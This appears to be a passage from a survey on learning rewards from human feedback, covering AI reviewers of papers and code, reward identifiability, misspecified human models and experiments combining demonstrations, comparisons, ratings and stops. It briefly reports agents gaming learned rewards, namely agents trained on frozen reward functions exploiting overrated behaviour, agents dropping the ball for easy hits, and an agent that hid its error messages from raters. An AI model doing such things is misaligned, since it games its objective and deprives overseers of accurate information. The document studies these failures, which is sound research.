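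In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied 82 papers submitted to *Nature* and its sister journals, and found that an AI reviewer repeated about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human did (27% and 26%). Two AI reviewers agreed much more often than two humans did. When the researchers paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of AI pairs matched, compared with 3% of human pairs, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would. Overlap between reviewers can also help estimate how many flaws they all missed.

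Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging the quality of 2,960 criticisms from both kinds of reviewer. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticism is correct | Criticism is correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
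| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but fewer trivial points. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped by forcing it to choose its strongest. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer made, and 82% of those were correct. Scientists praised the AI reviewers for work that people often skip, such as reading the submitted code.

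AI reviewers do far worse when the relevant knowledge is specific to one project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. People had raised 1,912 valid concerns about 446 proposed changes. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project recovered 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of these concerns, and 6.9% combined. Where the outcome was known, the people who wrote the files had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three reviewers missed. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers treated acting on a concern as one sign that it was valid.

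Missing content was the most common human concern in the wider study, at 24.6% of human comments compared with 5.4% of AI comments. But omissions don't explain the low recovery rates, because the three AI reviewers recovered 4.2%, 3.4% and 0.8% of the concerns about missing content, close to their rates for concerns of all kinds. They may have given the instruction files little attention. Most instruction-file changes in the study were made alongside changes to other files, and about a third of the reviews by the weakest system, Codex, were under 600 characters.

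Some of the reviews were also wrong in ways that could mislead. In one case, a person pointed out that a file referred to a nonexistent folder, while an AI reviewer praised the same file for its correct folder structure.

### Finding more flaws without more false alarms

A reviewer who comments on everything will find most flaws, so a detection rate means little by itself. Evaluating a reviewer requires both recall, the share of real flaws it reports, and precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Litvak measured only recall. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and the 11 systems he ranked made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and some of the rest may have identified real problems in the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

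False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 explanations contain an invented detail, and readers perform as they did in Park and colleagues' study. They flag 33 of the 50, but also 147 of the 950 sound explanations, so only 18% of their flags are right. If the 50 flawed explanations are missing a step instead, readers flag 20 of them, and only 12% of their flags are right. A developer who trained a model on these flags would penalise many more sound explanations than flawed ones.

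One false alarm can also lead to others. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. When the tool misjudged an early statement, it also flagged many of the steps that followed. These knock-on errors made up 44% of its false alarms, but a person who corrects the first mistake can quickly dismiss the rest.

McAleese and colleagues found that critics which reported more problems caught more real bugs but also invented more. This trade-off isn't always strict. In Kim and colleagues' automated test, precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, and recall is the share of human criticisms meeting that standard that the reviewer also makes. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%. Raising the limit to 15 increased recall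 to 42% with no loss of precision, so the lower limit had apparently kept out some good criticisms. But this recall counts only flaws that human reviewers had found, so it can't show whether either group missed an omission.

Ordinary users of AI reviewers complain more about false alarms than about missed errors, perhaps because they can see only the false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues put their system online and received 283 negative votes on its comments. An AI judge classified 39% of these comments as describing problems that did not exist, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable requests for detail. It judged another 22% to be correct despite the negative votes.

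Asking AI reviewers to look harder for omissions could lead them to report things as missing that are in the paper. This was one of the scientists' most frequent complaints about AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, but lines 489 to 496 describe the correction and give its equation. Such a claim is often harder to reject than a claim that a sentence is wrong, because somebody has to know or search the whole paper rather than reread one sentence.

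## What unlimited feedback of one kind leaves undetermined

Some of the gaps described so far are sampling problems, which more feedback would eventually solve. If ambulances use a road at all, a car that drives there every day will sooner or later pass one. But the missing warning is a problem of identifiability. However many times people compare the two answers that recommend ibuprofen, the results will fit a reward function that values the warning just as well as one that ignores it.

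### Rewards that leave the same record

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what infinite data of each kind can settle. They treat a source of feedback as a function *f* that takes the true reward function and returns the data people would produce if they had that reward in mind. If two reward functions give the same data,

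*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂)

then no amount of data from that source can tell them apart. So *f* sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and unlimited data reveals only which group contains the true one. The technical term is that the reward function is partially identifiable.

One source ranks as strictly less ambiguous than another if it separates every pair of reward functions that the other separates, and at least one more. Some sources can't be ranked against each other, because each separates pairs that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

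Ambiguity is often harmless. If a robot only has to reach a charging point by the best route, it makes no difference whether arriving is worth 1 point or 100. The ambiguity matters only if the reward functions in the group lead to different behaviour where the robot will work.

### What demonstrations and comparisons settle

An expert who always acts optimally shows which actions are best in the states she visits, but not how much better they are than the alternatives. Any reward function that makes the same actions optimal fits her demonstrations equally well. In states she never visits, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there better than what she did.

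An expert who makes occasional mistakes reveals more than one who makes none, if she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). A larger β means a more reliable expert. With unlimited demonstrations, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is, but two ambiguities remain.

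One is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Here Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, so they don't affect which action is best. Without discounting, it is like paying someone 5 points to enter the kitchen and charging 5 points to leave.

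The other concerns actions with random outcomes, where demonstrations reveal only the average reward. Suppose a robot falls one time in ten when it crosses a wet slope, and the demonstrations show that the average reward for crossing is −1. The reward might be −1 whether or not the robot falls, or it might be −10 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. If worn tyres later make the robot fall half the time, the average reward stays at −1 in the first case but drops to −5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not only on the action.

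Comparisons can determine how much a fall lowers the reward, because people can compare a run that includes one with a run that doesn't. Suppose people see full trajectories and choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every trajectory up to one shared constant. If people prefer one trajectory to another 73% of the time, its reward is 1 point higher, and combining enough of these differences relates the rewards of all the trajectories. But the constant stays unknown, so comparisons can't show whether the best trajectory is acceptable. If people only compare trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state has its own constant, as each prompt does in RLHF. More ambiguity remains when raters see only part of what happened, as with the agent that hid its error messages.

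In theory, comparing short clips determines the reward for every possible step exactly. But this assumes that people also compare single steps with an empty clip, which amounts to asking whether a step is better than nothing.

A rater who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who does. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 5 and 10 points or 0, 9 and 10. A consistent rater ranks them the same way in both cases. Now suppose a robot must choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 6 points, so the robot should take it in the first case and refuse it in the second. An inconsistent rater would reveal the difference, because she would confuse 9 with 10 more often than 5 with 10. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on her mistakes following exactly the assumed pattern.

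### Two rewards that agree until the path closes

Suppose a robot carries tools from a house to a shed, and its developers are considering two reward functions, A and B. Both subtract 1 point per step, but B also subtracts 20 points for crossing the flower bed.

| Route | Steps | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Across the flower bed | 12 | −12 | −32 |
| Around the hedge | 16 | −16 | −16 |

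A robot with either reward function, A or B, takes the paved path. If workmen dig up the path, a robot with reward A crosses the flower bed and a robot with reward B goes around the hedge.

While the path is open, an owner who always takes the best route walks along it under either reward function, so her demonstrations never show which one she has. If she chooses between routes with β = 1, she crosses the flower bed on about 12% of walks under A and practically never under B, so a few dozen walks are probably enough to distinguish them. With β = 5, she makes fewer mistakes and crosses it only about once in 22,000 walks under A. Unlimited demonstrations would still distinguish the two reward functions, but no real owner will provide enough of them.

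A consistent rater prefers the path to the flower bed in either case, so that comparison doesn't resolve the question. Asking her to compare the flower bed with the hedge would resolve it with a single answer, but somebody has to think to ask about two routes the robot never takes. Corrections and interventions reveal nothing while the robot keeps to the path. Once the path closes, the owner can stop the robot if it heads for the flowers, though it may already have crushed a few. A critique could resolve the question earlier if she happened to write "keep off the flowers".

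One demonstration with the path closed would also be enough. Earlier research showed that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, for rewards that don't depend on an action's outcome. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a method for selecting the environments. The method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a reliable rough estimate of the reward. It then collects more in whichever environment should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. It can select only from environments that somebody has prepared, so it would never close the path by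 itself.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

To learn from feedback, a robot needs a model of how people's feedback depends on what they want. The reward-rational choice model from Jeon and colleagues provides one for many kinds of feedback, though not for all. It has three parts: the set of options the person chose from, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, and the noise level β. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is

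exp(β × *r*(*c*)) / (sum of exp(β × *r*(*c*′)) over all options *c*′)

where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that *c* stands for. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best option. With two trajectories and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on screen | That trajectory |
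| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could perform | That trajectory |
| Push on a robot arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Staying put or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might give | Any trajectory that fits the words |

The meaning of a choice depends on the other options available. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but it can take into account that the person could have told it to stand still if she had wanted that. Studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so the model interprets a thumbs-down by comparing what the robot did with what the person expected. A thumbs-down may therefore mean that a robot that usually does well did worse than usual.

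After each choice, the robot multiplies the probability of every candidate reward function by the probability that a person with that reward would have made this choice. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Confident conclusions from a wrong model

Suppose a visitor to the garden doesn't know about the paved path. She knows a 16-step route around the hedge and a 20-step route along the road, and takes the shorter one. The robot doesn't know about the road and assumes that she chose between the paved path and the route around the hedge. It considers it equally probable that she wants to minimise steps (−1 point per step) or maximise them (+1 point per step).

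With β = 1, the robot is 99.8% sure after this one walk that she prefers long walks. With β = 0.1, it allows for more mistakes and is only 65% sure. But more data makes it more certain of the wrong answer, and if she takes the same route ten times, it also reaches 99.8%. Adding the road to the options would help somewhat, since someone who liked long walks would probably have taken it. With β = 1 and one walk, the robot's certainty would fall to 88%.

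In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) measured how much reward a robot lost when it was wrong about which options a person had. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava in small simulated worlds. When it wrongly assumed that the person could have chosen something better, but its list included all of her real options, the average loss was 0.23. When its list also left out some of her real options, as in the garden, the average loss was 2.06. The median loss was zero in every condition, so a few large losses account for most of that average. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a large set of options, although they tested this only with simulated people.

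The noise level matters too, and many researchers simply set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too low is much safer than setting it too high. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. But if she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

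They also estimated β by measuring how well people pursued a known goal. This improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted, but not from those who were too optimistic about their luck. In a study with seven real users, they deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. A robot that assumes the same β for both kinds of feedback will therefore give too much weight to one or too little to the other.

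People also depart from the model in ways that no value of β can capture. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who plans only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a better one further off. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more damage than the irrationality itself. The standard model of comparisons may also be wrong for short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding that people's choices depend less on the total reward in each clip than on how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods assume a person's behaviour stays the same over time, which is doubtful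 for anyone still learning the task.

### How much a small modelling error matters

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it can. If the robot's assumed discount rate differs from the person's by any amount, the learned reward can be at least half the maximum possible distance from the true one. This happens because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount rate. A Φ of 1,000 in some state has no effect on choices at a rate of 0.99, but at 0.98 it is worth about 10 points per visit, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. A slightly wrong model of how actions affect the environment can cause an equally large error.

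A wrong β, by contrast, is harmless in their setting, because with unlimited demonstrations it only rescales the learned reward. This doesn't contradict Ghosal and colleagues, whose robots learned from only a few pieces of feedback and could give one mistake too much weight.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct cases where a tiny modelling error ruins the result, but argue that these are contrived. They prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person if, roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This condition fails in some simple navigation problems. They then had ten people play a spacecraft-landing game, in which players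 often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to how people played, the error in the learned reward shrank.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. Better models of people therefore probably help in ordinary cases, but a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out implausible reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't ruled out too.

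Learning the model of the person from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. The visitor who walks around the hedge might like long walks, or might like short walks and be bad at finding them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a method that looks for the simplest joint explanation will always admit degenerate explanations.

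### Limited data, attention and time

Most of these results assume infinite data. Skalse and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much a dataset of a given size reveals, and the owner who crosses the flower bed once in 22,000 walks shows how much a finite dataset can miss. The theory also treats the reward function as the only unknown, but learning the true reward function would not enable a car to tell an ambulance from a white van.

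The basic models also don't account for people's limited attention. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from other people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot tells the person which aspects her demonstrations left unclear and asks for more. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) argue that this returns the work to someone who has already struggled with it. Their robot asks her to compare trajectories that differ in the neglected aspects, and tells her what to look at. If two trajectories differ only in something she isn't attending to, her answer carries no information. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the better-chosen questions and the explanations each helped, and they helped more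 together. But the robot can only ask about aspects on a list it has been given.

Feedback also doesn't show how much time or effort it took to give. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people are error-prone, even if they are equally error-prone at both, but did not count the time or mental effort that either requires. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot could easily factor in time and effort when deciding what to ask. It would first need this information, which may vary widely between people, since a demonstration that takes a skilled operator a minute may take a new user most of an afternoon.

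## Experiments that combine several kinds of feedback

Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of feedback can leave less ambiguity than using either alone, but their proof assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the benefit also depends on how much of each kind developers collect and how they combine them.

Developers can combine several kinds of feedback in three main ways. They can use them in sequence, for example by having a robot copy a few demonstrations and then improve through comparisons. They can train a separate reward function on each kind and average the scores. Or they can use joint inference to find a single reward function that makes all the feedback probable at once.

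### Demonstrations, then comparisons, in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested demonstrations followed by preferences on nine video games in which the agent couldn't see the score. An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's own play. The agent trained on a reward function learned from these comparisons, and the annotator compared clips of its new play. This cycle ran 500 times. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points. The largest budget was 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours.

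In two of the games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Points are rare in these games, so an unskilled agent produces many pairs of clips in which nothing is scored, and the annotator can only call them equal. Demonstrations help because they take the agent to places where its clips differ. They can also save time. In Q\*bert, about an hour and a half each of demonstrations and comparisons led to better play than nine hours of comparisons alone.

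Adding the comparisons also improved on imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, although in two of the others the improvement depended on the budget or the set-up.

However, a poor demonstrator can limit the agent's performance. In the racing game Enduro, the agent easily beat the expert, and more comparisons raised its score only when it trained without demonstrations. The method rewards imitation throughout training, so the demonstrations worked against the comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation reward, the agent got better at Enduro but worse at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Developers would need to know how good their expert is before deciding how long to reward imitation.

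Gaps in the demonstrations can also carry over to the comparisons. In some runs, the system automatically generated extra comparisons by pairing a clip of the expert with a clip of the agent and marking the expert's as better. This helped in the three games where exploring is hardest but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

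Real annotators did clearly worse than the simulated one in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, they rated clips lower when the character died, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. The annotators also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

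Another experiment shows why annotators should keep comparing clips after the reward function seems finished. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward functions from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward rose while their real score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the reward function overrated. In normal training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and annotators can mark it as bad, but nobody was reviewing clips once the reward function was frozen.

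### Whether demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a general argument for starting with demonstrations. The method assumes that people want some weighted combination of known features, such as the height of a robot's arm and its distance from an obstacle. The robot roughly estimates the weights from demonstrations, then chooses comparisons that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

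The value of a question is its expected information gain,

H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights that the robot considers possible. A good question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily.

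Suppose the garden robot considers it equally likely that crossing the flower bed carries an extra penalty of 20 points or no extra penalty. If the owner's choices follow the usual model with β = 1, asking her to compare the paved path with the flower bed would give the robot an expected 0.06 bits of information, because she would probably choose the path in either case. Asking her to compare the flower bed with the route around the hedge would give 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a choice between two options. Asking her to compare the paved path with itself would give none, because her answer would be random whatever the penalty. An older method called volume removal gets this wrong. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives a pair of identical options the highest possible rating.

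So the robot can find the useful question by itself, even though the question is about two routes the robot never takes. But this works only because an aversion to crossing the flower bed was already among the possibilities.

The same limitation affects the paper's stopping rule, which ends the questioning when even the best question would demand more of the person than the information is worth. The rule spares people pointless questions, but a robot can stop asking while still missing a feature entirely.

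Starting with demonstrations should give at least as much information as ending with them, because a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, and the robot can target its questions better after seeing one. This holds exactly for a single question. With a series, the robot chooses each question for its immediate value, which doesn't always produce the best series, so the guarantee is less secure than the paper's theorem suggests. The argument also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration either way, but someone who has just answered ten questions about fragile glasses might take more care to show how to handle them.

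In simulations of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all made more difference. In a separate test, one demonstration and ten questions taught a robot as much as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. In the robot-arm task, three demonstrations were worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task, which led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

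They also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then did the task in a rearranged scene, and people judged that it did better after the mixed training. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and in one of the test scenes the obstacle was closer to the robot. People did not find the mixed training easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison question.

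### Averaging separate reward functions

Averaging is the simplest way to use many kinds of feedback, because developers can train a reward function on each kind without changing the others. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six kinds of simulated feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections, in which an expert program continued from the same starting point as the agent and did better
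- descriptions, which gave a score to a whole group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

The experiments used ten simulated tasks. Six involved making a robot body walk, run, hop or swim, three involved driving on roads, and one involved pushing an object with a robot arm. Each dataset contained 10,000 pieces of feedback of one kind, far more than most projects could collect from people.

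Separately trained reward functions use different scales, so the researchers standardised each one's output by subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged all six. On HalfCheetah, a running task, an agent trained on this average did as well as one trained on the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than an agent trained on a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

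Averaging can hide a dangerous state, because reward functions trained on feedback that never included that state still score it. Suppose one of the six reward functions has learned from corrections that a state is dangerous and scores it at −3. The other five have no relevant data and happen to score it at +1. The average is +0.33, so the state looks slightly better than normal.

Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reward functions with lower uncertainty, by dividing each score by its uncertainty before combining them. If the reward function that reflects the danger has an uncertainty of 0.2 and the other five have 2, the weighted average falls to −1.67, and the agent would avoid the state. But this works only if the other five have high uncertainty there. Neural networks often give confident scores to states unlike any in their training data, and Metz and colleagues list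 poorly calibrated uncertainty as a possible reason for the mixed results.

Leaving out a kind of feedback sometimes helped. In an earlier test on HalfCheetah, every pair of feedback kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind, and adding them tended to lower the result. These scores alone aren't a good reason to stop collecting corrections, because in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' blind-spot experiments, adding corrections to demonstrations considerably improved the detection of failures. Both results can hold, since a kind of feedback can be poor for teaching an agent to run fast but good for finding where it fails.

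### Fitting one reward function to all the feedback

Joint inference avoids separate scores. Baur and colleagues, whose model of when people stop a run appeared earlier, combine it with similar models of comparisons, demonstrations and ratings. The method starts from the probability of each candidate reward function, P(*R*), and updates it with all the feedback at once:

P(*R* | all feedback) ∝ P(*R*) × P(demonstrations | *R*) × P(comparisons | *R*) × P(ratings | *R*) × P(stops | *R*)

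If the ratings never involved a certain state, they are equally probable whether that state is safe or dangerous, so they don't affect the conclusion about it. A few stops near the danger can then settle whether the state is safe. Exact calculation is too slow for large problems, so the method trains a neural network to approximate the result. The network estimates the reward for every state and how uncertain that estimate is.

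Drawing these estimates as a map shows what each kind of feedback contributes. Baur and colleagues did this for small worlds of ten by ten squares, using simulated feedback. After two demonstrations, the map had little uncertainty along the expert's paths but left large areas undetermined. After 256 comparisons, it covered much more of the world but could give a high reward to squares that weren't especially good but that the agent often passed through. This is probably because such squares appear in many of the preferred clips and get some of the credit. Ratings reliably located the goal but showed little about the squares around it. Stops marked the dangerous areas but gave little guidance on where to go instead. The map from the combined feedback came close to the true one.

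Comparisons covered these small worlds well because the clips came from an agent moving at random, which soon visits most of a hundred squares. A car can't explore a city that way, so both comparisons and ratings would leave much larger areas without feedback.

The researchers trained policies on the learned rewards and scored them on a scale where 0 matches acting at random and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, the policies scored 100 in a world with a cliff, 100 in one with sparse rewards, and 95.3 in one with a trap. Averaging separately trained reward functions gave 54.9, 94.1 and 47.3 in the same worlds. In the sparse world, demonstrations alone scored 95, and adding stops raised this to 100. On a simulated moon landing, however, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, beating both the full mixture and the policy trained on the true reward.

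### The same amount of feedback, divided up

Part of the mixture's advantage came from having more feedback. In the small worlds, it used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, while each single kind was tested with only its own portion of that feedback. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback, either all of one kind or split between several. A search program tried at least 125 settings for each combination, including different splits, and kept the best one.

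| World | Best single kind | Best pair | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse rewards | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |

With equal budgets, combining all four kinds of feedback did worse than the best single kind in two of the three worlds and about the same in the third. Sixteen pieces of each kind may be too few for any of them to be useful. The best pairs look better, but each is the highest of six noisy results, with standard errors up to about 12 points. Only the best pair in the cliff world was far ahead of everything else. On the three larger control tasks, mixtures came close to the best single kind, matched it or beat it.

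The search could have given nearly the whole budget to the most useful kind of feedback, so the mixture probably did poorly partly because a good split is hard to find. Finding one would be even harder for real developers, who don't have the true reward that the search used to score every split.

"Equal" here also refers only to the number of pieces of feedback. A demonstration of a whole route and a single rating each count as one, although the demonstration would take a person much longer. Ibarz and colleagues instead counted hours of human time, which is closer to what a project pays for.

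### When one kind of feedback is unreliable

If one kind of feedback is misleading, the others might compensate for it. Baur and colleagues tested this by making one kind much noisier than the method assumed or, for stops, by making the simulated person much slower to press the button. When the unreliable kind was comparisons, ratings or stops, policies trained on the mixture kept at least 90% of their score in all three small worlds. Policies trained only on the unreliable kind sometimes kept as little as 10%.

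Unreliable demonstrations were much more harmful, cutting the mixture's score to 38% of its normal level in the cliff world and 50% in the sparse one. Corrupting all four kinds of feedback at once had about the same effect, with scores of 43% and 50%. Bad demonstrations did less damage in the trap world, where the mixture kept 77% of its normal score.

The size of the mistake partly explains this. The simulated demonstrator acted almost at random, with β = 0.1, while the method assumed a near-perfect expert with β = 10. Under that assumption, an expert choosing between two actions would pick one that is 1 point worse only about once in 22,000 times. A demonstration contains many such choices, and every wrong one counts heavily against the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards a low β therefore matters even more for demonstrations in a mixture. The advice also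 fits the results in Enduro and with the robot arm, where weak demonstrations held back learning from comparisons.

The tests corrupted feedback with simple noise, and all but the last corrupted only one of the four kinds. But a human error can affect several kinds of feedback at once. A person who believes that a robot should hurry will probably demonstrate hurrying, rate it highly and prefer it in comparisons, and the mixture would then count these related mistakes as three independent pieces of evidence.

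### Choosing the kind of feedback during training

A robot can decide as it learns which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, rather than following an order or split fixed in advance. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for robots that can do their task but haven't learned about its side effects. In the paper's example, a robot can cross a room but hasn't learned to avoid breaking vases.

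The robot first sorts states into clusters with similar features, for example squares with a vase on carpet and squares with a vase on a hard floor. In the first round, it asks about equal numbers of states from each cluster. After each round, it compares what the person said about its actions with what its model had predicted. Clusters with bigger surprises get more of the next round's questions, but every cluster gets at least one. If three clusters account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the surprise and the robot can ask about 20 states, it asks about 12, 6 and 2 states from those clusters.

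Next the robot chooses a format for the whole round. It can ask the person to approve or reject actions, correct them, pick the safer of two, or demonstrate a safe action, which the robot compares with its own. Approvals and corrections also come in versions where the person says how serious the side effect is. The robot chooses based on how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond. Formats that the robot has rarely used get a bonus, so it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to work well at first. The robot has to be given the effort levels and response rates in advance.

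In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. Avoiding damage made trips longer. In a city where the robot should stay off the grass, a robot using this method took about 49 steps per trip on average, compared with 36 for one that ignored the grass and 51 for one that knew the true penalties from the start.

The study also tested fixed pairs of formats, and the best order varied. When the robot had to push a box past hazards, asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better with a small budget. In the room with vases, demonstrations worked better after corrections. This doesn't contradict Bıyık and colleagues, whose argument applies when the person gives demonstrations unprompted and the robot chooses only the questions. In this study, the robot requested both demonstrations and corrections, in states it had selected. Bıyık and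 colleagues note that the best order is less clear when the robot can choose the timing of several kinds of feedback.

A robot that asks about every cluster is less likely to overlook a whole type of situation. But it may ask only one question per round about a cluster where the first few answers were unsurprising. If 5% of the states in that cluster are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that ten rounds of one question each will include none of the dangerous ones.

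The clusters also depend on the features the designers supply. In the room with vases, the features were whether a square had a vase and whether it had carpet, exactly the information that determined the damage. The car that can't tell an ambulance from a white van would put both in one cluster. The simulated people in these tests always gave accurate answers, so the method hasn't been tested with someone who approves requests without reading them.

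### Average reward and undiscovered failures

Most of the feedback in these five studies came from programs that knew the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that this can make a method look better than it is, since their human annotators taught the agent to be passive or drop the ball and the simulated annotator didn't. The studies judged success mainly by average reward, average damage or how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. None counted how many separate failures each mixture revealed.

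A good average across games can hide a serious failure in one of them, even when the feedback includes excellent demonstrations. In the game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and has to return to the surface. The expert averaged about 74,000 points, but no mixture of demonstrations and comparisons taught the agent to resurface, and one version with the full budget averaged about 500. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the agent could earn more by staying down and shooting enemies, because the penalty for ending the game was small and the comparisons didn't show how much more valuable it was to bring rescued divers to the surface. This failure lowers only one result in a summary of nine games.

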